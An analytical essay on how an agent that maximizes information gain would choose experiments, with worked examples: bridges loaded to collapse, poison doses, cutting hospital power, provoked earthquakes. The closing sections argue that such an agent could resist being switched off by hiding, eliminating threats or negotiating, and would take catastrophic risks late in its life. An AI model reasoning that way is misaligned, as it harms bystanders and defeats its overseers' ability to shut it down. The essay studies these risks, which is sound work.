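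Asking questions is even less disruptive. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses the same measure of information to choose which causal links to ask an expert about, and *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) uses it to choose what a shopping assistant asks a customer.

These examples weaken the claim that some harmful experiment is more informative than every harmless one, but they do not show that a knowledge-seeking agent would avoid harm. Khanzadeh and colleagues designed their program to favor edits that take little effort, and a knowledge-seeking agent has no such instruction.

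### Predicting experiments the agent never runs

Orseau and colleagues proved in 2013 that the knowledge-seeking agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, which is unusual. Leike explains that Bayesian agents in general are guaranteed to learn only the consequences of the policy they follow, and can stay wrong about other policies forever.

The result depends on a link between information and error. A plan's expected gain is the average divergence between each hypothesis's prediction and the agent's forecast. The true environment, μ, is one of the hypotheses, so its share of that average cannot exceed the whole:

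w(μ) × divergence of the forecast from the truth ≤ expected information gain of the plan

Suppose an agent assigns a posterior probability of 0.1 to the true hypothesis, and none of its available plans has an expected information gain above 0.001 bits. Then the agent's forecast for every available plan, including those it never carries out, is within 0.01 bits of the true hypothesis's forecast.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* uses this link in a proof about a related agent that also collects rewards. A prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount to learn, so the expected information gain shrinks toward zero. The probability the agent assigns to the true environment also stays above some positive level. Its forecasts therefore become accurate for all plans up to any fixed length.

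The agent therefore has no reason to perform a destructive act whose outcome it can already predict. Suppose a workshop has ten sealed machines, again with eight equally likely mechanisms. If all ten share one design under every hypothesis, opening the first yields 3 bits and opening the others yields nothing. If the designs are unrelated under the agent's hypotheses, opening each machine yields 3 bits, and the agent opens all ten unless another action yields more information. It breaks fewer machines when its hypotheses let it generalize from one machine to the others.

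The theorem is a weak restraint because it describes the end of learning and doesn't limit what the agent destroys along the way. Near-certainty also doesn't stop a maximizer. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the second machine has a different mechanism, opening it still yields about 0.11 bits on average, and the agent will open it unless another action offers more.

A related result shows how dangerous it can be to demand complete knowledge. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved, under an assumption about the true environment, that a reward-seeking agent guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any computable environment ends up destroyed or incapacitated. In an online discussion, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one participant objected that real agents know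 the laws of physics will not change tomorrow, so they can skip most of this exploration. The respondent agreed that physics is fairly safe, but argued that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

Predictions about untried actions also depend on having the right hypotheses. Khanzadeh and colleagues' program stops experimenting on a network once its remaining candidate explanations agree about every permitted edit, then certifies the results of edits it never made. When the true explanation was among the candidates, all 1,728 runs ended with a correct certificate. In one test on networks that no candidate described, every candidate wrongly assumed that changing one internal unit would affect the output, and 97% of the runs ended with a false certificate. The program never tested that assumption because it experimented only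 where the candidates disagreed. Adding twenty random tests exposed 69% of these errors.

A knowledge-seeking agent has the same blind spot. A designer could correct this by adding random experiments, but some might be harmful, and the agent would run them without expecting to learn from them.

### Computing instead of experimenting

An ideal Bayesian agent learns nothing by thinking, because its posterior depends only on its prior and its observations, and it already knows what every hypothesis predicts for every action. A real machine has to calculate those predictions. It may have the laws of mechanics and the measurements of every beam in a bridge, but not have worked out the load at which the bridge would fail. If it does the calculation, it may no longer need to load the bridge until it falls.

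Simulation can replace an experiment when the agent is uncertain only because it has not finished calculating. If hypotheses make different predictions, simulating them doesn't show which one is true. Simulating both wirings of the two lamps shows what the agent would see in each case, but the agent still has to switch a lamp to find out which wiring is real. Sometimes the simulation also needs data from a destructive experiment. The AI that Scott Alexander imagined dissected a few thousand people before running its simulations.

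Simulation can also help an agent choose its experiments. Zhang and colleagues trained their program on simulated causal systems drawn from its prior before running it on the test system. They note that a large mismatch between the prior and the real system would still be a problem. Cooper and Velasquez's program instead runs four candidate interventions in the environment at each step and trains a copy of the learner on the results to see which improves the copy most. This works because the environment is a simulation. In a laboratory, the program would have to perform all four experiments to choose one.

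An agent that maximizes information gain will not necessarily prefer simulation to experiment. Formally, a calculation has an expected information gain of zero, because it adds no observation. A designer who wants the agent to simulate before it experiments has to count the unknown results of calculations as part of its uncertainty. Even then, the agent may prefer an experiment that gives the answer sooner. If information loses half its value with each step of delay, a simulation that takes four steps longer than a crash test to give the same answer is worth one sixteenth as much. The agent would crash the car unless it expected later observations of the intact car to be worth more than the difference.

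## How strong an experiment the objective prefers

An agent can either hold a lamp on or leave it alone, but most interventions vary in strength. To learn how a bridge responds to weight, an agent could park a bicycle or a column of trucks on it. If heavier loads always give more information, an agent that maximizes information gain will choose the trucks. Whether they do depends on how the agent's uncertainty about the result changes with the strength of the intervention.

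### Information and force in a linear model

Suppose the bridge sags in proportion to the load, and the agent doesn't know how much it sags per tonne. If x is the load, θ the unknown sag per tonne and y the reading on the gauge, then

y = xθ + noise

The agent's beliefs about θ form a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of τ. The noise in the gauge is also Gaussian, with a standard deviation of σ. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, a survey of the field, give the posterior for any model of this kind. It is another bell curve, and in this case its variance (the square of the standard deviation) satisfies

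1 / posterior variance = 1/τ² + x²/σ²

The entropy of a bell curve falls by 1 bit each time its width halves, so the gain is half the base-2 logarithm of the old variance divided by the new one:

expected information gain = ½ log₂(1 + x²τ²/σ²)

With τ and σ both set to 1, the formula gives these values:

| Strength of the trial, x | Expected information gain |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.007 bits |
| 1 | 0.5 bits |
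| 10 | 3.3 bits |
| 100 | 6.6 bits |

A stronger trial always yields more information, without limit, but the gain grows slowly once the signal is well above the noise. Each doubling of the load then adds about 1 bit, so going from 10 tonnes to 20 adds as much information as going from 50 to 100. Damage usually grows faster than that, so anyone who gave it even a little weight would stop at a moderate load. The knowledge-seeking agent gives damage no weight, so it keeps increasing the load even though each extra tonne adds less information than the last.

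The load enters the formula only through xτ/σ, the agent's uncertainty about the sag divided by the noise in the gauge. Cutting the noise to a tenth therefore yields exactly as much information as multiplying the load by ten. A better gauge lets the agent learn more without doing harm, but the agent still has reason to increase the load, because a strength of 10 with the better gauge yields 6.6 bits.

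### Gentle repetition as a substitute for force

Independent trials add their contributions to the posterior. For n trials at the same strength, the formula becomes

expected information gain = ½ log₂(1 + n x²τ²/σ²)

The information gained depends only on n x², where n is the number of trials and x is the strength of each. One trial at strength 10, four at strength 5, 25 at strength 2 and 100 at strength 1 all give n x² = 100 and yield 3.3 bits. A patient agent can therefore learn as much from 100 light loads as from one load ten times heavier.

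This equivalence requires the noise to be independent in each trial, because repetition cannot average out an error that stays the same. It also requires the sag to be proportional to the load, however heavy the load is. If the steel gives way at 8 tonnes under some of the agent's hypotheses but not others, no number of 1-tonne trials will tell those hypotheses apart.

Even where gentle trials can replace strong ones, the agent may not prefer them. If the bridge survives heavy loads, a hundred trials at strength 10 yield 6.6 bits, twice as much as a hundred at strength 1. The agent has a reason to choose gentle trials only if strong ones would end the series early.

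Suppose a trial at strength 10 gives one good reading and brings the bridge down. An agent with a horizon of one step expects 0.5 bits from a light load and 3.3 from the heavy one, so it chooses the heavy one. With ten steps, light loads alone yield 1.7 bits. The agent does best with nine light loads followed by the heavy one, for 3.4 bits, because on the last step it has no later readings to lose. With a thousand steps, light loads alone yield 4.98 bits and ending with the heavy load raises the total to 5.05, so the agent still brings the bridge down, but later.

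Discounting makes the agent cause the collapse sooner. If information loses half its value with each step of delay, an endless series of light loads is worth only 0.73 bits at the start, because most of its information comes late and is heavily discounted. The heavy load is worth 3.3 bits. Even if information loses just 1% of its value per step, the endless series is worth about 3 bits, so the agent still starts with the heavy load.

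### Optimal designs sit at the edge of the permitted region

The gain always rises with x, so the formula alone doesn't determine a best strength. Statisticians avoid the problem by choosing a design region, the set of conditions under which they are willing to run trials. Atkinson and Woods (2015), in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, write that an experimenter has to specify this region, a model and a criterion before calculating an optimal design.

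D-optimality, the most widely used criterion, minimizes the region of remaining uncertainty about all the unknowns. In the linear model with Gaussian beliefs, its Bayesian version ranks experiments in the same order as expected information gain. For a straight line with unknown slope and intercept, the classical D-optimal design puts half the trials at each end of the allowed range.

Suppose the agent has ten trials, may use loads from 0 to 10 tonnes, and doesn't know the height of the unloaded bridge. The precision of the slope estimate depends on the sum of the squared distances between the loads and their average. Five trials at 0 tonnes and five at 10 give a sum of 250, while ten evenly spaced loads give about 102. The evenly spaced design therefore needs about two and a half times as many trials to measure the slope as precisely.

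Extending the region to 20 tonnes moves the best design to 0 and 20 tonnes. The calculation does not account for how much the bridge can bear, so whoever sets the region must impose any such limit. For an agent acting on its own, the region is everything it can do.

Atkinson and Woods point out that a design with trials only at the two ends provides no way to check the model. Trials at two loads cannot show whether the relationship is curved. If the agent thinks the relationship might be a parabola, the D-optimal design puts a third of the trials in the middle but still keeps the other two thirds at the ends.

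### Learning programs that choose outlying data

Computer scientists found the same tendency in active learning, in which a program chooses the examples it learns from. MacKay (1992), in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, derived three criteria for choosing data, depending on what the program should gain information about. *Adaptive design and analysis of supercomputer experiments* (2008) describes the method that grew out of his work, in which the program picks the candidate input whose output it can predict least precisely.

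With constant Gaussian noise, this rule follows from the formula for the bridge. If s is the program's uncertainty about the noise-free result, the gain is ½ log₂(1 + s²/σ²). For the bridge, s is xτ, so it grows with the load. In other models, s is largest where the program has the least data nearby. Data from ordinary operation covers ordinary conditions, so s tends to be largest outside that range. People often keep a machine or a patient within a range because conditions outside it do damage. After an agent has watched a system for a long time, the most informative experiments left may therefore be drastic ones.

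In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) tested a program that maximized information about its model's parameters. The program had to sort points on a plane into two classes, and it could choose 50 points from a pool of 100,000 and be given their correct classes. It tended to choose points at the far extremes, whether or not they mattered to the task, and it learned to classify ordinary points less well than a program that chose at random. Enlarging the pool made its predictions worse because a larger pool contained more extreme points.

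The researchers also constructed an extreme case. A program has to predict an unknown curve on the interval from 0 to 1, but it measures the curve at M, 2M and so on up to M². The curve's values at such distant points are practically unrelated, and under the researchers' assumptions each measurement yields half a bit. With M equal to 100, the program collects 50 bits about the curve but learns essentially nothing about that interval. As M grows, the total information gain tends to infinity while the information about the interval tends to zero.

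For this curve, unlike the bridge, a measurement at 10,000 yields the same half bit as one at 100, because the agent's uncertainty about the curve levels off with distance. An agent with this model benefits from keeping its measurements well separated, but it has no reason to push any single one ever further out. The preference for ever greater force comes from the assumption that the effect keeps growing in proportion to the cause.

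Such an agent can still favor edges. Jarl, Scragg and Bånkestad (2026), in *Correcting Boundary Bias and Observation Independence in Bayesian Experimental Design*, had a program map unknown functions by always measuring where the expected gain was highest. It placed 56–58% of its measurements within a twentieth of the side length from an edge of a square, and 84–99% that close to a face of a cube. Designs that scattered points evenly placed 20% and 27% in those regions, respectively. On the surface of a sphere, which has no edge, the program spread its measurements out.

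This happens because a point near an edge has neighbors on only one side, so other measurements reveal less about it. For the same reason, a measurement there reveals less about the rest of the region. *Adaptive Local Kernels Formulation of Mutual Information* (2021), a paper on choosing which buildings to inspect after an earthquake, argues that edge measurements waste much of their information. In Jarl and colleagues' tests, the program sometimes reconstructed the function less accurately than an evenly scattered design fixed in advance.

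In these Gaussian models, as in the linear model of the bridge, the posterior variance depends on where the agent has measured, not on what it found. As long as the agent keeps its settings for noise and smoothness fixed, it could plan its entire series of experiments before seeing a single result. A sign of damage would not make it more cautious on the next trial, because no reading changes which trial is the most informative.

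The remedies in this literature tell the program which region matters. Bickford Smith and colleagues had their program maximize information about predictions for a specified range of inputs instead of information about the parameters, and it then did better than random choice. Cohn (1994), in *Neural Network Exploration Using Optimal Experiment Design*, asked how to act "when the only goal is to learn as much as possible". His program controlled a simulated two-jointed robot arm and minimized its average error over a range of positions that he chose. It moved the arm through paths that covered the range well, and with 100 examples it was as accurate as it would have been with about 3,380 random ones. Cohn treated the need to avoid "failure" states as beyond the scope of his work.

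A knowledge-seeking agent has no such range, because how its environment behaves under extreme conditions is part of what it wants to know.

A different limitation is that all of MacKay's criteria assume the hypothesis space is correct, which he thought might be "their main weakness". An agent that is wrongly certain of the straight line would break the bridge to get a reading and then misinterpret it.

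### Why the strongest dose can teach nothing

The agent stops preferring stronger experiments when it already knows what they will do. Suppose a poison comes in 16 doses, numbered from weakest to strongest. All subjects die at or above the same threshold dose, which is equally likely to be any of the 16, so the agent starts with 4 bits of uncertainty. Dose 16 kills under every hypothesis, so testing it yields no information. Dose 8 kills under eight hypotheses and not under the other eight, so testing it yields one bit.

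There is no noise here, so the expected gain is simply the entropy of the forecast:

| Dose | Probability of death | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | 0.34 bits |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0.81 bits |
| 8 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 12 | 3/4 | 0.81 bits |
| 15 | 15/16 | 0.34 bits |
| 16 | 1 | 0 bits |

The objective rewards experiments whose results the agent cannot predict, and the result of the most extreme dose is predictable. But the table is symmetric, so dose 1, which kills one subject in sixteen on average, scores the same as dose 15, which kills fifteen in sixteen.

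The agent finds the threshold with exactly four subjects by testing the middle of the remaining range each time. Each subject has an even chance of dying, so two die on average. A more careful experimenter could start at dose 1 and go up one dose at a time until a subject died. That takes 8.4 subjects on average and never kills more than one. Both methods yield the same 4 bits, so an agent with time for either has no preference between them. An agent that has only four steps, or that discounts later information, prefers the first method, which kills about twice as many subjects on average.

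Real subjects differ in what they can survive, so toxicologists replace the sharp threshold with a curve. In the logistic model, the logarithm of the odds of death rises linearly with the dose, so the probability of death follows an S-shaped curve. In the classic data set, from Bliss (1935), eight groups of about 60 beetles each received a different level of an insecticide.

Atkinson and Woods show that the D-optimal design for this curve uses two doses. Half the subjects get a dose that kills 17.6% of them, and half get a dose that kills 82.4%. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes this as bracketing the steep part of the curve. A single dose in the middle would help locate the curve but couldn't show how steep it is. Doses that kill almost everybody or almost nobody are a poor choice because the results hardly vary. As a rule of thumb, Atkinson and Woods suggest using doses that 15%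 to 85% of subjects respond to.

The average of 17.6% and 82.4% is 50%, so half the subjects die, just as in the search for a sharp threshold. Half also die if the poison is weak. As the assumed effect of each unit of poison shrinks, the two best doses move apart without limit, and halving the effect doubles their distance from the middle of the curve. The agent adjusts the force to the toughness of the subject, so toughness protects a system only if it can withstand everything the agent can do.

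These doses are optimal only if the agent assumes roughly the right curve. In one of Atkinson and Woods's examples, an experimenter chooses doses for a curve that is a quarter as steep as the real one. The low dose then kills almost none of the subjects and the high dose kills almost all of them. The experiment needs about 17 times as many subjects, half of whom still die, to match the precision of the best design.

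The middle dose also stops restraining the agent when it controls more than one variable. Suppose the agent can give a poison and an antidote whose effects cancel out. It can then raise both doses together without limit while the chance of death stays at one half. Atkinson and Woods use the same algebra to show that designs with two variables need explicit limits on the allowed settings, because extreme settings no longer guarantee a predictable result.

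### How engineers limit informative tests

Industrial engineers have dealt with this conflict for decades. To control a plant, such as an oil refinery or a chemical works, they need a model of how it responds to its valves and heaters. They build one by changing the inputs and recording what happens, a process called system identification. The plant is usually running during the test, and large changes can spoil the product.

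Rivera, Lee and colleagues (2003), in *"Plant-Friendly" System Identification*, call a test plant-friendly if it is informative but also meets the demands of industrial practice. According to *Plant Friendly Input Design for System Identification*, operators want small adjustments, small swings in the inputs and outputs, and a short test, while identification works best with persistent disturbance, a signal well above the noise, and a long test. The paper treats these as competing objectives and calculates how much of one an engineer has to give up for the other.

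The bridge formula implies that if the operator halves the permitted swing, the engineer needs roughly four times as many independent trials to learn the same amount. The operator also wants the test to be short. Because the plant has to keep producing while the test runs, the engineer accepts a less precise model. An agent that values only information has no product to protect, so it would use the largest swing the equipment allowed for as long as the plant kept giving useful readings.

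## Provoking rare events instead of waiting for them

In a few days, an engineer can learn how a refinery responds to its valves, because operators adjust them all the time. Learning what happens when a main pump fails is harder, because the pump may run for years without failing. The engineer can wait for a failure or switch the pump off. An agent that maximizes information gain has the same choice about any rare event it can cause.

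### How often an event happens and what it does

Suppose a hospital's mains power fails on about one day in a thousand. An agent might be unsure how often the power fails, or whether the backup generator would start when it does. Causing an outage would help the agent learn whether the generator starts, but not how often the power fails on its own.

To learn how often the power fails, the agent watches whether it fails each day. As with any observation, its expected gain can't exceed the entropy of its forecast. For an event with probability p, this limit is the binary entropy:

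H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For p = 1/1000 it is about 0.011 bits a day.

The agent usually learns less than 0.011 bits, because much of that may be noise. For example, a sound power supply might never fail, while a worn one might have a 1 in 500 chance of failing each day. If the agent considers both equally likely, it gains only about 0.001 bits on the first day. It gains the full 0.011 bits only if every hypothesis specifies the day of the failure. If the agent knows that the power will fail exactly once in the next 1,000 days, and each day is equally likely, it gains 0.011 bits on the first day and about 10 bits over the whole period.

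Cutting the power would not help here, because an outage that the agent causes doesn't show how often outages happen on their own. To learn faster, the agent can watch more hospitals. A thousand hospitals with the same unknown failure rate and independent power supplies provide as much information about that rate in one day as one hospital does in a thousand days.

### Waiting compared with provoking

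Now suppose the agent knows the failure rate but not whether the generator works. The generator either always starts or never does, with equal probability, so the agent has 1 bit to learn. It gains the whole bit at once if it cuts the power. If it waits, it gains the bit only when an outage happens, so

expected information gain from waiting n days = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Days of waiting | Expected information gain |
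|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 bits |
| 30 | 0.03 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.63 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.99995 bits |

An agent with a horizon of one day expects a thousand times as much information from cutting the power as from waiting for an outage. With a horizon of 10,000 days, it expects only 0.00005 bits more from cutting the power. *Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) proved that information gains add up in expectation, so an agent with a fixed life span and no discounting values a late bit as much as an early one. The long-horizon agent would still cut the power if nothing else differed, because it maximizes information gain. But it would wait if the extra outage lost it more than 0.00005 bits, for instance by interrupting its other measurements.

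Discounting makes waiting less attractive. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) describes an agent that multiplies the value of information or reward by a factor γ for each step of delay, and gives its effective horizon as 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95, the agent plans about 20 steps ahead. If h is the effective horizon and w the average wait for the event, then waiting for 1 bit is worth roughly

h / (h + w) bits

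The average wait for an outage is 1,000 days. Waiting is therefore worth about 0.02 bits to an agent with an effective horizon of 20 days, 0.5 bits if the horizon is 1,000 days, and 0.91 bits if it is 10,000 days. Cutting the power is worth 1 bit at all three horizons.

An agent can have a short horizon without being impatient. Sun and colleagues interpret the discount as a chance of 1 − γ at each step that the agent will be forced to leave its environment. An agent that values later information as much as earlier information, but expects a 5% chance of being removed each day, therefore behaves as if γ were 0.95. A greater risk of removal gives it more reason to cut the power now.

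Waiting also makes the agent miss other information if it has to stay by the generator. If it could learn 0.01 bits a day elsewhere, it would give up 10 bits over an average wait of 1,000 days to gain 1 bit. It could avoid this loss by leaving a recorder on the generator and reading it later. An early answer may also help the agent choose better experiments afterwards, a benefit that the formula for waiting leaves out.

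### Accelerated life tests

For commercial reasons, engineers often have little time to test their products. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, give the example of a communications satellite whose makers may have only eight months to test components that should last 10 or 15 years. Few components would fail in that time under normal use, so the makers run accelerated life tests, which wear components out faster than normal use does.

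The mildest method is to use the product more. One washing-machine bearing has a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. At 112 loads a week, half the bearings fail within about 10 months, and the first failures provide useful information within weeks. More drastic tests raise the temperature, humidity or voltage above normal. Engineers then use a model to estimate from the results how long the product would last in ordinary use. Provoked failures can help show how often natural ones happen, but only if the model is right.

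Engineers also heat and shake products just to find out what breaks. Escobar and Meeker warn that it is very risky to use such tests to predict what happens in normal use.

These tests destroy many units, but they are samples that the manufacturer can replace, and nobody is relying on them.

### Deliberate faults in running software

Software engineers sometimes break parts of a system while customers are using it, a practice called chaos engineering. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes how Netflix does this. Netflix's software has fallbacks for when a component fails. Like the hospital's generator, these fallbacks run less often than what they replace, so engineers are less sure that they work.

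In one example, the service that stores where each viewer stopped watching fails for a randomly chosen 1% of users. Engineers compare them with another 1% for whom it still works. If the fallback works, viewers in the first group lose their place but can still play videos.

Because these experiments affect real customers, Netflix limits them in several ways:

- They run only on weekdays from 9 to 5, when engineers are likely to be at work.
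- Together they can affect no more than 5% of traffic in any region.
- The program stops an experiment early if it detects too much harm to customers.
- A companion program scores possible experiments by how likely they are to expose a weakness, gives unsafe ones a negative score, and never runs those.

Some of the experiments Netflix rejects would teach little anyway, because engineers already know that a service with no fallback will fail. But it also gives up useful information. A fault might affect only one uncommon brand of television, and a 1% sample would probably miss it. Testing more owners of that brand would help, but Basiri and colleagues were reluctant to expose more of them to failures. An agent that valued only information would not be reluctant.

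Engineers could avoid the risk to customers by testing a copy of the system, but *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) notes that a copy is usually smaller than the real system and may not reveal some defects. It also notes that faults in the real system can corrupt data and cost money. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of the practice, reports that several authors have reservations about experimenting on live systems and that others recommend starting with small experiments.

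### Searching for rare failures in simulation

Engineers can provoke a disaster in a simulation without hurting anyone. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The researchers looked for near collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

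In nearly six million ordinary simulated encounters, one version of the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X allowed a near collision about once in 5,700. Because these events are so rare, Lee and colleagues used a program that controlled the pilots' random maneuvers and learned which ones brought the aircraft together. It found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters with an earlier version. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the program searched each encounter many times for a failure.

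The program also earned more reward for more probable sequences of events. Without this, it could have found many failures that hardly ever happen, since almost any system fails if everything around it goes wrong at once. Even so, some of the failures it found were very unlikely, such as one in which one aircraft turned unusually sharply while the other happened to be descending fast.

Detailed simulators take a lot of computation to run. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) reduces this by finding failures in a crude simulator first and using them to guide the search in a detailed one. Even a failure found in a detailed simulator reveals only what follows from the simulator's model.

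### Provoking earthquakes

Geologists can't make spare faults the way manufacturers can make spare bearings, so they usually put sensors near a known fault and wait for it to slip. At the BedrettoLab, in a tunnel under the Swiss Alps, researchers are instead trying to make a fault slip by pumping water into it.

According to The Star's *Scientists trigger earthquakes on purpose in Switzerland* (2026), researchers injected 750 cubic meters of water over four days in April 2026, aiming for a magnitude 1 earthquake. The injection set off about 8,000 small quakes, the largest of magnitude −0.14, and nobody felt them at the surface. The researchers were surprised that some happened on other faults that crossed the target.

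In *Activating a Natural Fault Zone in the Swiss Alps*, Meier, Selvadurai and colleagues (2026) explain that the main danger is a rupture that grows beyond the intended size. Scientists can't be sure it will stop in time because they don't know exactly how a rupture starts, spreads and stops, which is also why they want to run the experiment. Experiments on rare events often have this problem. An agent that is uncertain how far damage will spread can learn this only from an experiment whose damage might spread further than it expects.

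The Swiss team keeps people out of the tunnel during high-rate injections and controls the pumps from Zurich. In earlier experiments nearby, its rule was to suspend pumping if a quake reached magnitude 0 or the ground moved faster than 2.5 millimeters per second. The researchers expect local damage to the tunnel at about 30 millimeters per second. They estimate the risk before each experiment and update that estimate with the new data.

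### When a provoked event differs from a natural one

Provoking an event may not show what would happen naturally. Netflix's engineers once made a service return errors and found that the rest of the system coped. Later, in a real incident, none of the service's servers appeared in the directory that other programs used to find them, a failure the test had not reproduced. *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls* (2020) lists basing faults on real events as a principle of chaos engineering.

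Too much stress can also cause a different kind of failure from the one being studied. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of light-emitting diodes (LEDs) at six temperatures and two currents, meant to predict their life at 20 °C and 20 milliamps. At the harshest setting, 130 °C and 40 milliamps, the LEDs failed in a new way. Including those data gave physically impossible estimates of life in ordinary use, so the analysts left the data out. The reliability engineer Evans, whom Escobar and Meeker cite, considered it reasonable to speed up failure tenfold, but thought much larger factors "tend to be figments of the imagination".

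This objection matters less to a knowledge-seeking agent than to an engineer. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the hospital's generator responds to a deliberate cut as it would to a natural outage, and a 10% chance that it does the opposite. An engineer who cares only about natural outages gains 0.53 bits from the cut instead of 1. The agent still gains 1 bit, because the generator's response to a deliberate cut is also a fact about its environment. It can learn the remaining 0.47 bits only from a natural outage.

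The agent therefore still has a reason to cut the power, and the difference between the two kinds of outage gives it a reason to keep watching afterwards. Similarly, it would count the LEDs' new kind of failure as a discovery.

### When the agent already knows the mechanism

An agent learns nothing from an event once it understands the event's causes and effects. This applies to rare events as it did to sealed machines that share one design. If the hospital's generator always responds to a power cut in the same way, a second cut yields 0 bits. The agent can gain even the first cut's bit without an outage if inspecting the generator's wiring would show whether it works.

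An information-maximizing agent would move on from a type of crash once it could predict it, but a program that seeks failures for their own sake does not. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the method Lee and colleagues used tends to keep finding the same types of failure, along with crashes that no driver could have avoided. Corso and colleagues had to add knowledge about driving to make the method find a wider range of failures.

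However, understanding small events may not be enough to predict large ones. Meier and colleagues write that it is unclear how well rock samples up to a few meters long represent faults that extend for kilometers. In laboratories, small foreshocks and slow slip commonly precede a larger slip, but they are often missing from records of major natural earthquakes.

The Swiss experiments have grown in steps for this reason. The largest quake was magnitude −1.6 in an early series, −0.5 in 2024 and −0.14 in April 2026, and the target is magnitude 1. Each step can reduce the uncertainty about the next, so small experiments may make some larger ones unnecessary. But a knowledge-seeking agent would have no reason to stop at magnitude 1 if its hypotheses still led to different predictions for magnitude 3.

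## What the objective protects: the agent's survival and its sources of information

Setting off a magnitude 3 earthquake would be a poor experiment for an agent standing in the tunnel, because if the rock crushed its sensors, it could learn nothing more. An agent that values only information therefore has a reason to keep itself working and to spare anything it can still learn from. These restraints come from the objective itself, without an added rule against harm. Their strength depends on how many bits of information the agent could lose.

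### Why the agent avoids traps

A trap is a state from which the agent cannot return and in which it can learn nothing more. In 2013, Orseau and colleagues proved that the knowledge-seeking agent avoids actions that lead into traps. They defined the agent for any prior and any countable hypothesis class, meaning one whose members can be listed one after another. In their toy experiments, the agent behaved as they expected.

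An agent that maximizes expected information gain avoids traps it understands, because it expects to learn nothing inside them. Once it is in a trap, all the hypotheses it still considers agree on what it will observe, whatever it does, so every action has an expected gain of 0 bits. Suppose an agent can either shut itself in a dark, empty room forever or run one experiment a day for ten days, each with an expected gain of 1 bit. If it already knows what the room is like, it expects 0 bits from going in and 10 bits from the experiments, so it chooses the experiments.

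The objective protects the agent only from traps the agent foresees. If none of its hypotheses describes a trap behind a certain door, it has no reason to stay out. Even a prior that gives some weight to every computable environment can be a poor guide. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives examples of such priors that make the reward-seeker AIXI behave badly, and shows that AIXI can keep the bias of its prior indefinitely. The paper suggests extra exploration, similar to a knowledge-seeker's, as one remedy. That would help an agent that wrongly expects danger, but not one that is already in a trap.

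The agent must also be able to represent its own destruction. The usual theory places the agent's reasoning outside the environment, where nothing can damage it. In his MIRI interview, Orseau said that such an agent can still predict that a falling anvil would destroy its sensors and limbs and so cut off its information. But the theory leaves out damage to the reasoning itself, such as someone editing the agent's code. Orseau added that an agent would probably have difficulty noticing changes to its memory.

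### An agent that can die

Ring and Orseau dealt with this problem in 2011 by putting the agent's code inside the environment, which could read and rewrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment ran the code. The agent was mortal in the sense that a change to its code could stop it from pursuing its goal.

For comparison, in "Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents", Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which scores 1 at each step if its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. They argue that a reward-seeker that controls its own inputs can end up behaving exactly like the survival agent, because it gives itself the maximum reward at every step and then only has to stay intact.

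The knowledge-seeker also has to stay intact to keep choosing its actions intelligently, but survival is not enough, because it needs observations it did not predict. Ring and Orseau wrote that the threat of death makes it "somewhat more timorous". In some environments the survival agent stops exploring. If an action has briefly deleted its code, the agent may never try that action again, and so never find out that it has become harmless.

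Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best suited to artificial general intelligence, because it does not feed itself false inputs and behaves as its designers intended. They did not ask whether it would harm anyone. They studied the older, entropy-seeking version of the agent and gave mostly informal arguments rather than theorems.

A wish to survive can make an agent more dangerous. Ring and Orseau mention that an agent with a fixed goal could reach safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. A knowledge-seeker could use the same methods. If it expects to learn another 200 bits and sees a 10% chance that people will switch it off, preventing the shutdown is worth an expected 20 bits.

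### What a risk costs in bits

Suppose the agent expects to learn another 200 bits over its horizon. It has one chance to run an experiment that would add 3 bits but has a 1% chance of ending all its later learning. The risk lowers its expected later learning by 1% of 200, or 2 bits, which is less than the 3 bits it gains, so the agent runs the experiment. Its expected total rises from 200 bits to 3 + 0.99 × 200 = 201. If a fatal accident would also keep it from reading the result, the expected total is 0.99 × 203 = 200.97, which is still more than 200.

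In general, the agent takes a risk when

information gained > chance of destruction × information still to come

The same 1% risk reduces the agent's expected information gain by 20 bits if it has 2,000 bits left to learn, but by only 0.2 bits if it has 20. The agent therefore becomes bolder as it runs out of things to learn. Discounting also makes it bolder. If it learns 1 bit a day and has a daily discount factor of 0.95, everything it will learn after today is worth only 19 bits. A 1% risk then reduces its discounted expected gain by about 0.2 bits, even if the agent could go on learning for centuries.

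If the experiment can wait and the agent doesn't discount future information, it can expect to learn more by collecting the 200 bits first and taking the risk last. By then it has no other information left to collect, so it will accept almost any chance of destruction in return for 3 bits.

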